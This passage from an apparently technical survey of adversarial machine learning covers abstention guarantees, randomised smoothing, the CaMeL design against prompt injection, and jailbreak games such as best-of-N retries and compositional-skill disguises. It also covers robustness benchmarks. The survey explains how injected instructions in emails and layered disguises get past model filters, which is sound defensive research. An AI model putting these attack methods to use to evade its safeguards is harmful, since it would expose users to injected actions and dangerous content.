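Refusals of ordinary inputs are rare for a different reason. Each round refuses more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. About 1/ε rules can therefore describe the refused region, which contains none of the *n* training examples because no round refuses one. Such a region is unlikely to contain more than a fraction of about *d*/(*n*ε) of new ordinary inputs, where *d* is the VC dimension. A smaller ε lowers the limit on errors but raises the limit on refusals, and the two are equal when ε is about √(*d*/*n*).

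With the constants and logarithms included, a million training examples and a million test inputs are enough to keep both the error rate and the refusal rate for intervals below 1%, with 99% confidence. In ordinary learning the error shrinks faster, as *d*/*n* rather than √(*d*/*n*), but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the slower rate is unavoidable in their setting. A defender may therefore need on the order of 10,000*d* examples to bring both rates down to 1%, where ordinary learning needs about 100*d*.

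Abstention alone would not be enough, because a learner that fixes its refusals in advance usually accepts at least one input it gets wrong, and an attacker who finds that input can repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, they found one image that a classifier misread and made 3,000 copies of it, each with one pixel changed very slightly. SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain when unsure, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 77% on the adversarial test. A simple relative of Rejectron kept both errors and refusals low. It trains a second classifier to tell test images from training images and refuses those that clearly belong to the test.

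This guarantee needs no perturbation set, unlike the optimal rates for robust learning. Montasser describes abstention as a way to get meaningful guarantees for arbitrary test inputs. Under this guarantee, an answer is correct if it matches the true label of the submitted input. But the guarantee limits only the average error over a batch, as the defence of Głuch and colleagues does, so it does not rule out a single damaging answer.

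### The price of a refusal and the cost of computing it

The slow rate comes from limiting errors and refusals separately. Kalai and Kanade instead give each refusal a fixed penalty and minimise the total penalty on the test batch. Their learner chooses its refusals to make this total as small as possible in the worst case over all rules that fit the training data. Suppose an error has a penalty of 1, a refusal has a penalty of 0.1, and an attacker has replaced 5% of the inputs. The average penalty per input is then at most 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, plus a term of order *d*/*n* (with a logarithm), which is about 0.0001 for intervals and a million examples. A learner that knew which inputs the attacker had replaced, and refused those, would have much the same guarantee.

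Both methods rely on finding the best rule in a class, which can take an infeasible amount of computation. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that judging only whole batches is no easier if the training distribution can be anything, because any efficient method that accepts or rejects whole batches can be turned into an efficient method that judges inputs one by one. Even for linear rules, an efficient method of either kind would also solve a problem that has been open for decades, learning rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or ..." from examples.

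One way around this obstacle is to let the learner obtain labels for points it chooses before the test inputs arrive, and Klivans and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for linear rules in this setting. The other is to assume a convenient training distribution while still allowing the attacker any test inputs. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) does this for training inputs that are uniformly random strings of *n* bits. It gives an algorithm that learns the "or of ands" rules in time *n*^O(log² *s*), where *s* is the number of "and" clauses. The exponent in the best earlier result grew roughly as √*s*. The new running time essentially matches known guarantees for ordinary learning on the same data, so the option to abstain adds little computation for uniformly random training data, which photographs and text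 are not.

### Attacks that arrive one at a time

Many systems must respond to each input before the next one arrives. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study a stream of ordinary inputs into which an attacker can insert any number of others. The learner answers or abstains on each input, then sees the correct label but never finds out whether the attacker inserted that input. Every wrong answer counts against the learner, but abstaining counts only if the input was ordinary.

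Even on thresholds, an attacker can force endless mistakes from a learner that must always answer. A learner that may abstain and knows the distribution of ordinary readings can avoid this. For a stream of a million readings, it follows a simple policy:

- While the interval that may still contain the cut-off has a probability above one in a million, the learner answers. A reading splits the interval in two, and the learner gives the answer that would place the cut-off in the more probable part. A mistake shows that the cut-off is in the other part, so the interval's probability at least halves. After 20 mistakes it is below one in a million.
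- From then on, the learner refuses every reading inside the interval. Fewer than one ordinary reading in the whole stream is expected to fall there.

*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) reports that, for a class of VC dimension *d* and a stream of *T* inputs, the 2023 learner makes at most about *d*² log *T* mistakes and, on average, 6*d* refusals of ordinary inputs. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduced these figures to about 3.5*d* ln *T* mistakes and an average of two refusals. For a million inputs, their learner makes at most about 48*d* mistakes, however many of those inputs the attacker inserts.

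These learners need to know what ordinary inputs look like. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that without this knowledge the total of mistakes and wrongful refusals over *T* inputs must grow at least as fast as √*T*, even for a class of VC dimension 1. Their construction divides a stream of a million inputs into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. One block, chosen at random, is ordinary, and the attacker writes the rest to look just like it. Each block has its own rare input with label 1, which earlier blocks do not help to predict. A learner that abstains on an input has a one in 1,000 chance of refusing an ordinary one, and its chance of being wrong if it answers 0 is of the same order. Over a million inputs, mistakes and wrongful refusals add up to hundreds whatever the learner does.

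Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, were the first to show that a learner without this knowledge can keep its errors to a vanishing share of the stream for every class of finite VC dimension. Their bound grew as *T*^(3/4), and Blanchard and colleagues lowered it to √(*dT*), the best possible bound. Both results assume that the attacker fixes the inserted inputs in advance. Similar guarantees against an attacker who reacts to the learner's answers exist only for more structured classes. For linear rules in *p* dimensions, these guarantees contain a factor of *p*⁵, which makes them useless for inputs the size of an image.

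Essentially the same √(*dT*) guarantee holds if the learner never receives the labels of inputs it refused, as long as it still receives feedback on its mistakes. One of the examples that Blanchard and colleagues give meets this condition, because a processor that guesses which way a program will branch soon gets the correct answer. A chatbot that gives someone dangerous advice may never receive such feedback.

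### Guaranteeing a single answer

All the guarantees so far concern averages or totals. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee about one particular answer, though only for small changes to the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier. They make many copies of an image, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classify the copies, and return the most common answer. If the classifier gives that answer to noisy copies with probability *p*, and *p* is above one half, then no alteration shorter than

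*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can change the result. Here length is Euclidean, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ.

For σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the radius *R* is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker making a change of length 1 could turn one value from black to white or shift 1,000 values by 8/255 each.

The proof uses the same geometry that helped the attacker when the data were Gaussian. The noisy copies form a Gaussian cloud around the image, and the classifier gives a different answer on 1% of the cloud. Altering the image by a distance *e* moves the cloud by the same distance. In the worst case, the points with a different answer all lie beyond a flat boundary directly in the cloud's path, and their share of the cloud rises to Φ(−2.33 + *e*/σ), which reaches one half only when *e* is 2.33σ. The guarantee holds for every classifier because it is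 based on this worst case. No larger guarantee is possible for a given *p*, since the classifier might have that flat boundary.

The defender has to estimate *p* by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.1%. Large radii need many samples. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, the certified radius is only about 4σ. More noise gives a larger radius for the same *p*, but it also makes the image harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for one CIFAR-10 classifier at two noise levels. With σ = 0.25, it was right on 86.6% of images but could certify none at a radius of 1. With σ = 1, it was right on 48.0% and certified the correct answer at that radius for 19.3%.

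Sun and colleagues reduce this conflict by choosing the noise level separately for each image. A second network chooses the level, and it is also smoothed so that an attacker cannot change its choice with a small alteration. The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs for which each method certified the correct answer.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, best noise level for each radius | Sun and colleagues, one system for all radii |
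|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 48.0% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 17.0% |

These radii are small compared with the changes that common attacks make. An attacker who changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes a change of length 1.74. Sun and colleagues' system certified only 8.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.75. Certifying each image took about 23 seconds on one graphics processor, although a prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies.

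The certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is right. It does not cover a sticker on a road sign or a reworded request, because such changes are not small in Euclidean distance. The smoothed classifier also abstains when the vote is close. An attacker can exploit this because, as Cohen and colleagues note, an alteration within the certified radius can split the votes almost evenly and force the classifier to abstain.

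### Limiting what a wrong answer can do

A defender can also accept that the model will sometimes be wrong and limit the consequences. Suppose a bank's chatbot can only choose among 50 replies that the bank's staff have approved. An attacker may be able to make it choose the wrong reply, but no input will make it explain how to build a weapon. This guarantee holds for any input and any model, as long as the few lines of ordinary software that print the chosen reply work correctly.

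Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) apply this principle to AI assistants in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the assistant will read, such as an email or a web page. Their system, CaMeL, separates the user's instructions from that material. Suppose the user writes, "Send Anna the report she asked for in her last email."

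1. One language model sees only this request and turns it into a short program: find Anna's last email, extract the name of the report, fetch the file, and send it to Anna.
2. A second language model reads the email and extracts the name. It has no access to tools, so it cannot send or delete anything.
3. An ordinary interpreter runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks each action against security policies before carrying it out.

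Hidden instructions in the email to forward the user's passwords to a stranger have no effect, because the program has no such step and the email cannot add one. Hidden text might still cause the second model to extract the name of a different file, such as a list of salaries. Anna would then receive the list unless the policy blocked it, for example by letting people receive only files they already have permission to read.

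CaMeL therefore controls which actions can follow from untrusted text, but relies on the models to interpret the request and the email correctly. If the user asks only for a summary of a web page, an attacker who controls the page can still make the summary false.

### Proofs about the surrounding software

The interpreter, the policies and the libraries they use are conventional programs, and attackers can exploit bugs in them too. Formal verification removes such bugs by proving, with a computer checking each step, that a program has a stated property on every input covered by the proof. For a long time it was too laborious for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

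AI has greatly reduced the work needed to formally verify software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it found. One proof shows that, for single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips, no input up to a certain size can cause a crash from a memory error.

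Unlike a PAC guarantee, this one doesn't depend on how inputs are distributed, so an attacker can choose any input within the size limit and the program still won't crash in that way. A guarantee this strong is possible because "memory error" has an exact definition and the program's code can be analysed line by line. The same technique could show that the software around an image classifier always decodes a picture safely and passes it on unchanged, but not that the classifier recognises a cat, because nobody has defined a cat in terms of pixel values.

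### What refusing and narrowing cost

A narrower system is less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks for AI assistants, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. That is a small loss for a firm guarantee, but someone also has to write CaMeL's policies, and users who have to approve too many actions may stop reading what they approve. The bank's chatbot loses far more usefulness, since it can say only 50 things.

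Attackers can also exploit refusals. In the interval example, an attacker who controls the batch can put 21 readings into each of 47 gaps, and the learner will refuse all of them. If the attacker chose the widest 47 gaps, which contain nearly a fifth of ordinary readings, and the learner kept refusing readings there, it would turn away nearly a fifth of its honest users. Rejectron's guarantee keeps such damage small when there are enough data, but only for inputs that resemble the training examples. In the experiment with letters, the algorithm was trained on lower-case letters and refused most capitals, even though they were honest inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that uneven refusals can harm groups missing from the training data, and say that collecting more representative data is often the better remedy.

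The deepest difficulty is that the theorems on abstention assume every input has a correct label and some rule in the class gives it, but people may disagree about which requests are "harmful". Goldwasser and colleagues show that if even the best rule is wrong on a fraction η of inputs, no learner can guarantee to keep both errors and refusals below √(η/8). If careful human judges disagreed with the best available rule on 5% of requests, this limit would be about 8%, however much data the developer collected.

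The text of a question may not determine whether a general-purpose chatbot should answer it. A nurse and a poisoner can ask about a lethal dose in the same words. Any rule based only on the question must treat them alike, so it either helps the poisoner or refuses the nurse. A developer can make the question answerable by narrowing the task, for example by offering the chatbot only to verified hospital staff. The system is then no longer general-purpose, and its safety depends partly on how well the hospital protects its passwords.

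## How much does an attacker gain from repeated tries and from moving second?

Repeated tries help an attacker enormously when failures have no penalty, but very little when they soon lead to a ban. Moving second lets an attacker see the defence before choosing an attack. This can give no advantage or a nearly decisive one, depending on how much of the defence the attacker sees. Attackers often have both advantages, but each calls for a different remedy. Bans limit the number of tries, while secrecy and randomness limit what the attacker can see.

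### What repeated tries are worth

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *K* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* = 0.001, a single try almost always fails, but 1,000 free tries succeed 63% of the time.

Now suppose that each failed try carries a 10% chance of a permanent ban, and let *s* be the attacker's chance of ever succeeding. The first try succeeds with probability 0.001. If it fails, the attacker escapes the ban with probability 0.9 and is back where they started, so

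*s* = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.9 × *s*.

This gives *s* = 0.0099, or about 1%. Each try is as likely to succeed as before, but the attacker now gets only about ten tries on average.

The 1% figure holds only if the ban ends the attack. An attacker with 100 accounts again has a 63% chance of success, because each account allows about ten tries, or about 1,000 in total. An attacker with an offline copy of the model can test as many attacks as they like on the copy and submit only what worked. If the developer has released the model openly, nobody can ban anyone from using it. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) treat full white-box access as typical for open models such as Llama and DeepSeek.

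Bans also catch honest users, which is a problem for the defender because the risk of a wrongful ban adds up over repeated requests. If the system wrongly bans someone on one request in 10,000, a user who makes 1,000 requests has nearly a 10% chance of losing their account. But persistent attackers are easier to spot, which helps the defender. *LaCache* (2026), a study of systems that store answers and reuse them for similar questions, estimates that one attack needs about 164 planted entries for a 50% chance of success, and that planting that many would make the attacker far more visible to ordinary monitoring.

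The formula also assumes that all requests are equally hard. If half of all forbidden requests succeed with probability 0.002 per try and the other half never succeed, the average is still 0.001, but 1,000 tries break only 43% of requests, and no number of tries breaks more than 50%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of difficulty with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It proves that the share of requests still unbroken after *N* tries then falls in proportion to *N*^(−α), where α is small if many requests are very hard. With α = 0.4 and an average success rate of 9% per try, about 26% of requests remain unbroken after 100 tries and 11% after 1,000. If all requests had the same 9% rate, fewer than one in 10,000 would remain unbroken after 100 tries.

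An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula suggests, because later tries are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Repeated tries also make successes harder to count, because the judge has more chances to report a false one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 2, a small model from 2023, on 50 undisguised forbidden requests. With one answer per request, it found no successes. With 100, a search for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, while a language model acting as judge counted half. A judge that wrongly reports success on 1% of answers will report at least one success for 63% of requests after 100 answers, even if every attack failed.

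### What moving second is worth

Suppose a defender can run only one of two filters on each request. Filter A misses forbidden requests written as poems, and filter B misses those written in a rare language. In a leader–follower (Stackelberg) game, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice, so the attacker picks the disguise that the chosen filter misses and always succeeds. In a simultaneous-move game, neither side sees the other's choice. If the defender picks the filter by coin toss for each request, either disguise works half the time.

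The coin is essential because the two filters have no equilibrium without randomness. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) defines such an equilibrium as a classifier and an attack that are each the best response to the other. With the two filters, the attacker always wants to match the filter, and the defender then wants to switch.

Even if the defender announces the odds of the coin toss in advance, an attacker who doesn't know the result still succeeds only half the time. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves more generally that if the defender chooses a classifier at random, the lowest risk it can guarantee equals the highest risk an attacker can force without seeing the classifier. An attacker who sees only the probabilities therefore gains nothing by moving second.

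This protection weakens with repeated tries. If the defender tosses a new coin for each try, an attacker who gets ten tries will succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. If the defender tosses the coin once and keeps the same filter, two tries are always enough.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measured what a defender loses by revealing whether it has hardened its image classifier against attack. The attacker crafts images on a substitute model, without ever querying the target, and must decide whether to harden the substitute too. In tests of nine attacks across 181 models, attacks generally worked better when both models were hardened or neither was. The table shows the target's average error rate under one attack on ImageNet.

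| Attacker's substitute | Target not hardened | Target hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Not hardened | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who must reveal whether the model is hardened should harden it. The attacker then uses a hardened substitute, and the error rate is 36.41%. A defender who can keep the choice secret should leave the model unhardened 21.5% of the time, which lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, to 36.07%, whichever substitute the attacker uses. Across 18 combinations of attack and dataset, revealing the choice raised the error rate by between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 cases and made no difference in the other seven.

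The loss is small because the defender's choice is easy to guess. In the example, an attacker who doesn't know it should still use a hardened substitute about 95% of the time. Fenaux and colleagues also assume that an open defender cannot randomise. A defender who randomised and published the odds of each choice, but not the result, would lose nothing.

Mądry and colleagues found that attacks can succeed much more often when the attacker has full access to the model (white-box) than when the attacker works from a similar copy. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a far larger gap for two defences that rely on how the prompt is worded or marked. About 1% of attacks from a fixed set succeeded, compared with more than 95% once the attacks were adapted to the defence. The adapted attacks also searched through many candidates, so this gap reflects repeated tries as well as moving second.

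### Attacks built from combined skills

*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who hides a forbidden goal behind a combination of skills, such as role-play, metaphor and translation into a rare language. The defender divides a limited budget among the possible combinations, and one unit catches every use of one combination. The attacker knows how well each combination is protected and uses the weakest, so extra protection on any other combination is wasted. The defender should therefore spread the budget evenly.

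For a single forbidden goal, a budget of *c* and *M* possible combinations, the attacker's chance of success is

1 − *c*/*M*.

The attacker's advantage comes from how quickly *M* grows, which the table shows for ten skills and a budget of nine. The last column assumes that each extra skill halves the value of the answer, because the attacker has to separate the useful part from the disguise.

| Skills combined | Combinations | Chance of success | Expected value to the attacker |
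|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 45 | 80% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 120 | 92.5% | 0.23 |

In the basic game, the attacker gains from every increase in *M*. Wu and colleagues prove that there is a best number of skills if answers eventually lose all their value as skills are added. In this example, that number is two.

The calculation also assumes that defending against one combination gives no protection against any other. If a single measure worked equally well against all of them, the number of combinations would not matter. In an experiment on GPT-3.5, an old model behind a filter, Wu and colleagues' attack produced useful answers 45% of the time with ten single skills and 50% with pairs. The success rate rose only modestly while the number of combinations grew more than fourfold, which may mean that real defences against one combination also protect against others.

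Wu and colleagues propose a defence that removes the attacker's combinatorial advantage by misleading the attacker. The defender pretends to fall for a certain combination but returns a harmless, useless answer. If the attacker mistakes this for a weak point and concentrates on it, the defender needs only one unit of budget to protect against each forbidden goal, however many combinations exist.

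This deception works only if the attacker cannot tell a useless answer from a useful one. An attacker who asks for malicious code can run it to check whether it works. The deception can also harm honest users, because a user the system wrongly suspects gets a bad answer instead of a refusal and may rely on it.

### How many queries an attack needs

The attacker in that game knows where the defence is weakest. A real attacker with only query access has to discover this, and can only search blindly if it learns nothing from failed attempts.

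Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, ask how many queries an attacker needs to do at least half as much damage as someone who knows the classifier completely. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training sample.

The lower bound on the number of queries comes from counting. The answers to *q* yes-or-no queries have at most 2^*q* possible combinations, so the attacker ends up with one of at most 2^*q* plans for altering inputs. If each plan works against only one in a million of the classifiers that training might have produced, an attacker needs at least 990,000 possible plans to succeed 99% of the time, and therefore at least 20 queries. A classifier is harder to attack in this way if its weaknesses depend heavily on the training sample.

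| Learner | Task | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | Two parallel lines of points | A constant number, however large the sample |
| Quadratic network | Two spheres in *d* dimensions | At least of order *d* |
| Nearest neighbour | Two parallel lines of points | At least of order *m*, the number of training examples |

The linear rule is easy to attack because an attacker can find two points on its boundary by repeated halving, and two points determine a line. A nearest-neighbour rule gives each input the label of the closest training example, so an attacker who finds its mistakes in one place learns almost nothing about its mistakes elsewhere. The result for the quadratic network, the kind with an ellipsoidal boundary that Gilmer and colleagues trained, relies on a simplified model of the network's errors.

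Głuch and Urbanke also show that a defender can force an attacker to make more queries by adding randomness to any accurate classifier, which at most doubles its ordinary error. But for inputs with 3,072 numbers and an attacker with 100 queries, this protects only against changes of about 1/5,500 of the distance between the classes, ignoring constants.

All these bounds concern attacks on a large share of inputs. An attacker who wants to alter one particular input may need far fewer queries.

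For language models, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, relate the number of queries to the information in each answer. If each answer leaks *I* bits about what the attacker wants to know, an attacker who accepts a failure rate of ε needs roughly

log₂(1/ε) / *I*

queries. For a failure rate of 1%, that is about 660 queries at 0.01 bits per answer and 66 at 0.1 bits. The formula is a guide for small leaks only, since one query is enough if its answer settles a yes-or-no question. It implies that a developer who shows users a model's reasoning or its word probabilities makes attacks cheaper, and experiments by Kaneko and Baldwin on seven models agree.

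An attacker can avoid repeated queries by crafting the input on another model and transferring it to the target. If the attacker knows the training sample and the training method uses no secret randomness, they can rerun the training and get an exact copy of the classifier without querying the target. More often, the attacker trains a substitute on similar data. Fenaux and colleagues point out that such an attack needs only one try on the target, so rate limits and bans don't stop it. But it is weaker than a direct attack. Against hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers, the best transfer attack they tested raised the average error from 12.3% to 29.5%.

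### Must the defender succeed every time?

A common saying in security is that attackers need to succeed only once, while defenders must succeed every time. This is true if failed attempts carry no penalty and one success does all the damage, as when a chatbot reveals a dangerous recipe. The ban example shows how much changes when failed attempts are penalised.

The saying is also misleading when an attack needs several successes. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who needs only one attempt to work from one who needs every attempt to work. Suppose a theft through a hijacked AI assistant takes ten steps, and the defender can stop it by noticing any one of them. If the defender has an independent 20% chance of noticing each step, the attacker gets through unnoticed only about 11% of the time (0.8^10).

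In *Shielded Analysis*, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) study games in which attacker and defender take turns. On the attacker's turn, a position is lost for the defender if at least one move leads to a lost position. On the defender's turn, it is lost only if every move does. Each side therefore needs one good move at each of its turns. A program can determine which side wins by working backwards from the forbidden outcomes. The defender could always prevent the forbidden outcome in all five versions of a small computer network that they examined, although in one version only 23% of machines stayed clean on average while the network was under attack. The method also needs a complete model of the system and an exact definition of the forbidden outcome.

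Cryptography shows that a defender can succeed practically every time, as with a password that takes 2^100 guesses to find. Cryptographers can prove such claims because they first define exactly what the attacker can do and what counts as a break. Their proofs usually also assume that some mathematical problem is hard. Villa and colleagues set up a similar game for AI systems, but they have to assume there is a test for whether an answer is helpful and harmless. They acknowledge that no algorithm can define usefulness for a general-purpose system.

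The saying is most accurate about how researchers judge each other's work. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that a paper on an attack has to show only that one system fails under some conditions, whereas readers expect a defence to work for many models and against attackers who adapt to it. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In 15 further surveys, the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1.

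These numbers are weak evidence about whether attackers or defenders are winning. The ratio was 2.1 to 1 at security conferences and journals but 1.12 to 1 at AI ones, so it depends partly on what each field tends to publish. Companies also have reasons to keep their defences private. One counterexample refutes a universal claim, so the literature would contain many broken defences even if most attacks failed in practice.

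### Repair after discovery

A defender who discovers a successful attack can move second by adding it to the training data, and the same attack may not work again. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, the successful attacks eventually stop. In the paper's game, the attacker sees the defender's current rule and alters inputs to fool it. After each success, the defender sees the altered input with its correct label and updates the rule. The total number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension of the class of rules, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force. The defender does not need to know in advance which alterations the attacker can make.

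Suppose the correct rule is one of a million thresholds, and the learner always predicts the label that most of the remaining thresholds give. Each successful attack then rules out at least half of the remaining thresholds, so at most 20 attacks can succeed. No learner can do much better, even one that knows the ordinary data distribution perfectly, because an attacker can force a number of successes proportional to the logarithm of the number of thresholds.

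The same guarantee is useless in practice for a large model. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters can represent at most 2^(16 billion) rules, so the halving argument only caps successful attacks at 16 billion.

The class must also contain a rule that no allowed alteration can fool. The sensor has no such rule, so repair would move its cut-off back and forth forever.

A defender can repair a failure only after learning that an attack succeeded, and people who extract forbidden answers from a chatbot have no reason to report it. Developers can attack their own models before release, but Montasser and colleagues warn that a model hardened against one attack method may still fail against a stronger one. Retraining also cannot take back a dangerous answer that someone has already saved, or fix copies of an openly released model that people have already downloaded.

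## What do image classifiers and Go programs show?

Image classifiers have become much harder to fool since 2017, but an attacker can still fool the best ones on about a quarter of test images by making very small changes. In Go, a program that plays better than any human lost most of its games against weak opponents trained to exploit it, and three kinds of defence failed. Both tests have exact rules, so they provide the clearest evidence of what the theorems mean in practice. The known impossibility theorems do not explain most of the failures in either test.

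### The standard image test

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In the standard test, the attacker knows everything about the network and may change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8/255 of the range. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly.

Weak attacks can make a defence look more robust than it is, so the public leaderboard RobustBench tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, and lists each entry's lowest accuracy under any attack.

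| Year | Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Extra photographs without labels | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 93.7% | 73.7% |
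| 2025 | Generated images, a newer type of network and longer training | 95.8% | 75.0% |

Wu, Song and colleagues reported the 2025 result in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Their result appears to be the highest published figure for an adversarially trained network, but it was not on the leaderboard in April 2026, when the top entry was still the one from 2024.

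Defenders' progress has slowed. The attacker's success rate fell from 56% to 34% in about three years, then took more than four years to reach 25%. But the early gains were real, because years of better attacks have lowered the measured accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' method under attack by less than two percentage points.

Whether 75% is reassuring depends on the attack. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) describe a network that correctly classifies 95.1% of unaltered images, 91.7% after changes of up to 2/255, and 72.0% after changes of up to 8/255. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is only 42.7%.

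Training against one kind of attack also gives only partial protection against another. Huang and colleagues list a large network trained against per-pixel changes that correctly classifies 69.8% of images after Euclidean changes of length 0.5. A network of the same design trained against the Euclidean attack correctly classifies 85.0%. The guarantees for robust learning assume that the learner knows the perturbation set, and this 15-point gap suggests how much accuracy a learner can lose by guessing the set wrong.

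The 75% is also an average over images. An attacker who can choose the image needs only one from the vulnerable quarter, and ten random images include at least one vulnerable image 94% of the time.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes than ordinary ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks averaged 93.7% accuracy, while the best ordinary network reached 99.5%, so the robust ones made about 13 times as many mistakes. Some of this gap comes from differences in design. Across all 98 CIFAR-10 networks trained against per-pixel changes, the average gap was 12.0 points against the best ordinary network but 7.6 points against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

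Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but their theorem does not explain why the early networks lost accuracy. The 2025 network beats the 2017 one by almost nine points on unaltered images and by 31 points under attack, so the 2017 network's loss of accuracy was avoidable. This fits the view of Yang and colleagues, who blamed the training methods. Accuracy and robustness might still conflict closer to the best achievable performance.

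### Generated images and robust overfitting

Much of the improvement since 2020 has come from training on images generated by diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. Wu and colleagues trained the same network on different mixtures of real and generated images and tested it with a gradient attack. Robust accuracy was 56.9% with real images alone, 73.6% with generated images alone, and 73.8% with nine generated images for every real one.

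The diffusion model had learned from the same 50,000 photographs, so its images added no new information about the world. The photographs must therefore already have contained enough information for a robust accuracy of about 75%, which earlier training methods failed to use. So this result does not confirm the theorem by Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning, although it may appear to.

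One symptom of that failure is robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls as training continues while accuracy on unaltered images holds steady. A simple remedy is to set aside some training images, measure robust accuracy on them during training, and keep the best version of the network. Huang and colleagues consider generated images arguably the most effective remedy so far. Results from Wu and colleagues support this. Although they kept the last version of each network instead of choosing the best, tripling the training time raised one network's robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.5%.

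The learners with optimal sample bounds avoid this problem by voting, while the record-holding networks rely on more varied examples.

Adversarial training that uses a single attack step to save compute can fail in a different way, called catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that its fast training method avoided this only half the time without a safeguard. With the safeguard, all four runs on CIFAR-10 avoided it, and the networks had a robust accuracy of 50.5%. The theorems on robust training do not cover these single-step methods.

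### An estimated ceiling near 90%

How far could larger networks and more generated images take this approach? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight sizes of network, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images. They then fitted formulas such as

loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*,

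where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but *E* stays. If the generated images were perfect, the remaining loss would correspond to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

Bartoldson and colleagues also used the formulas to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. Their resulting network had 79 million parameters and beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, by about one point with the same amount of training computation. This is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's law, which sets only a minimum network size.

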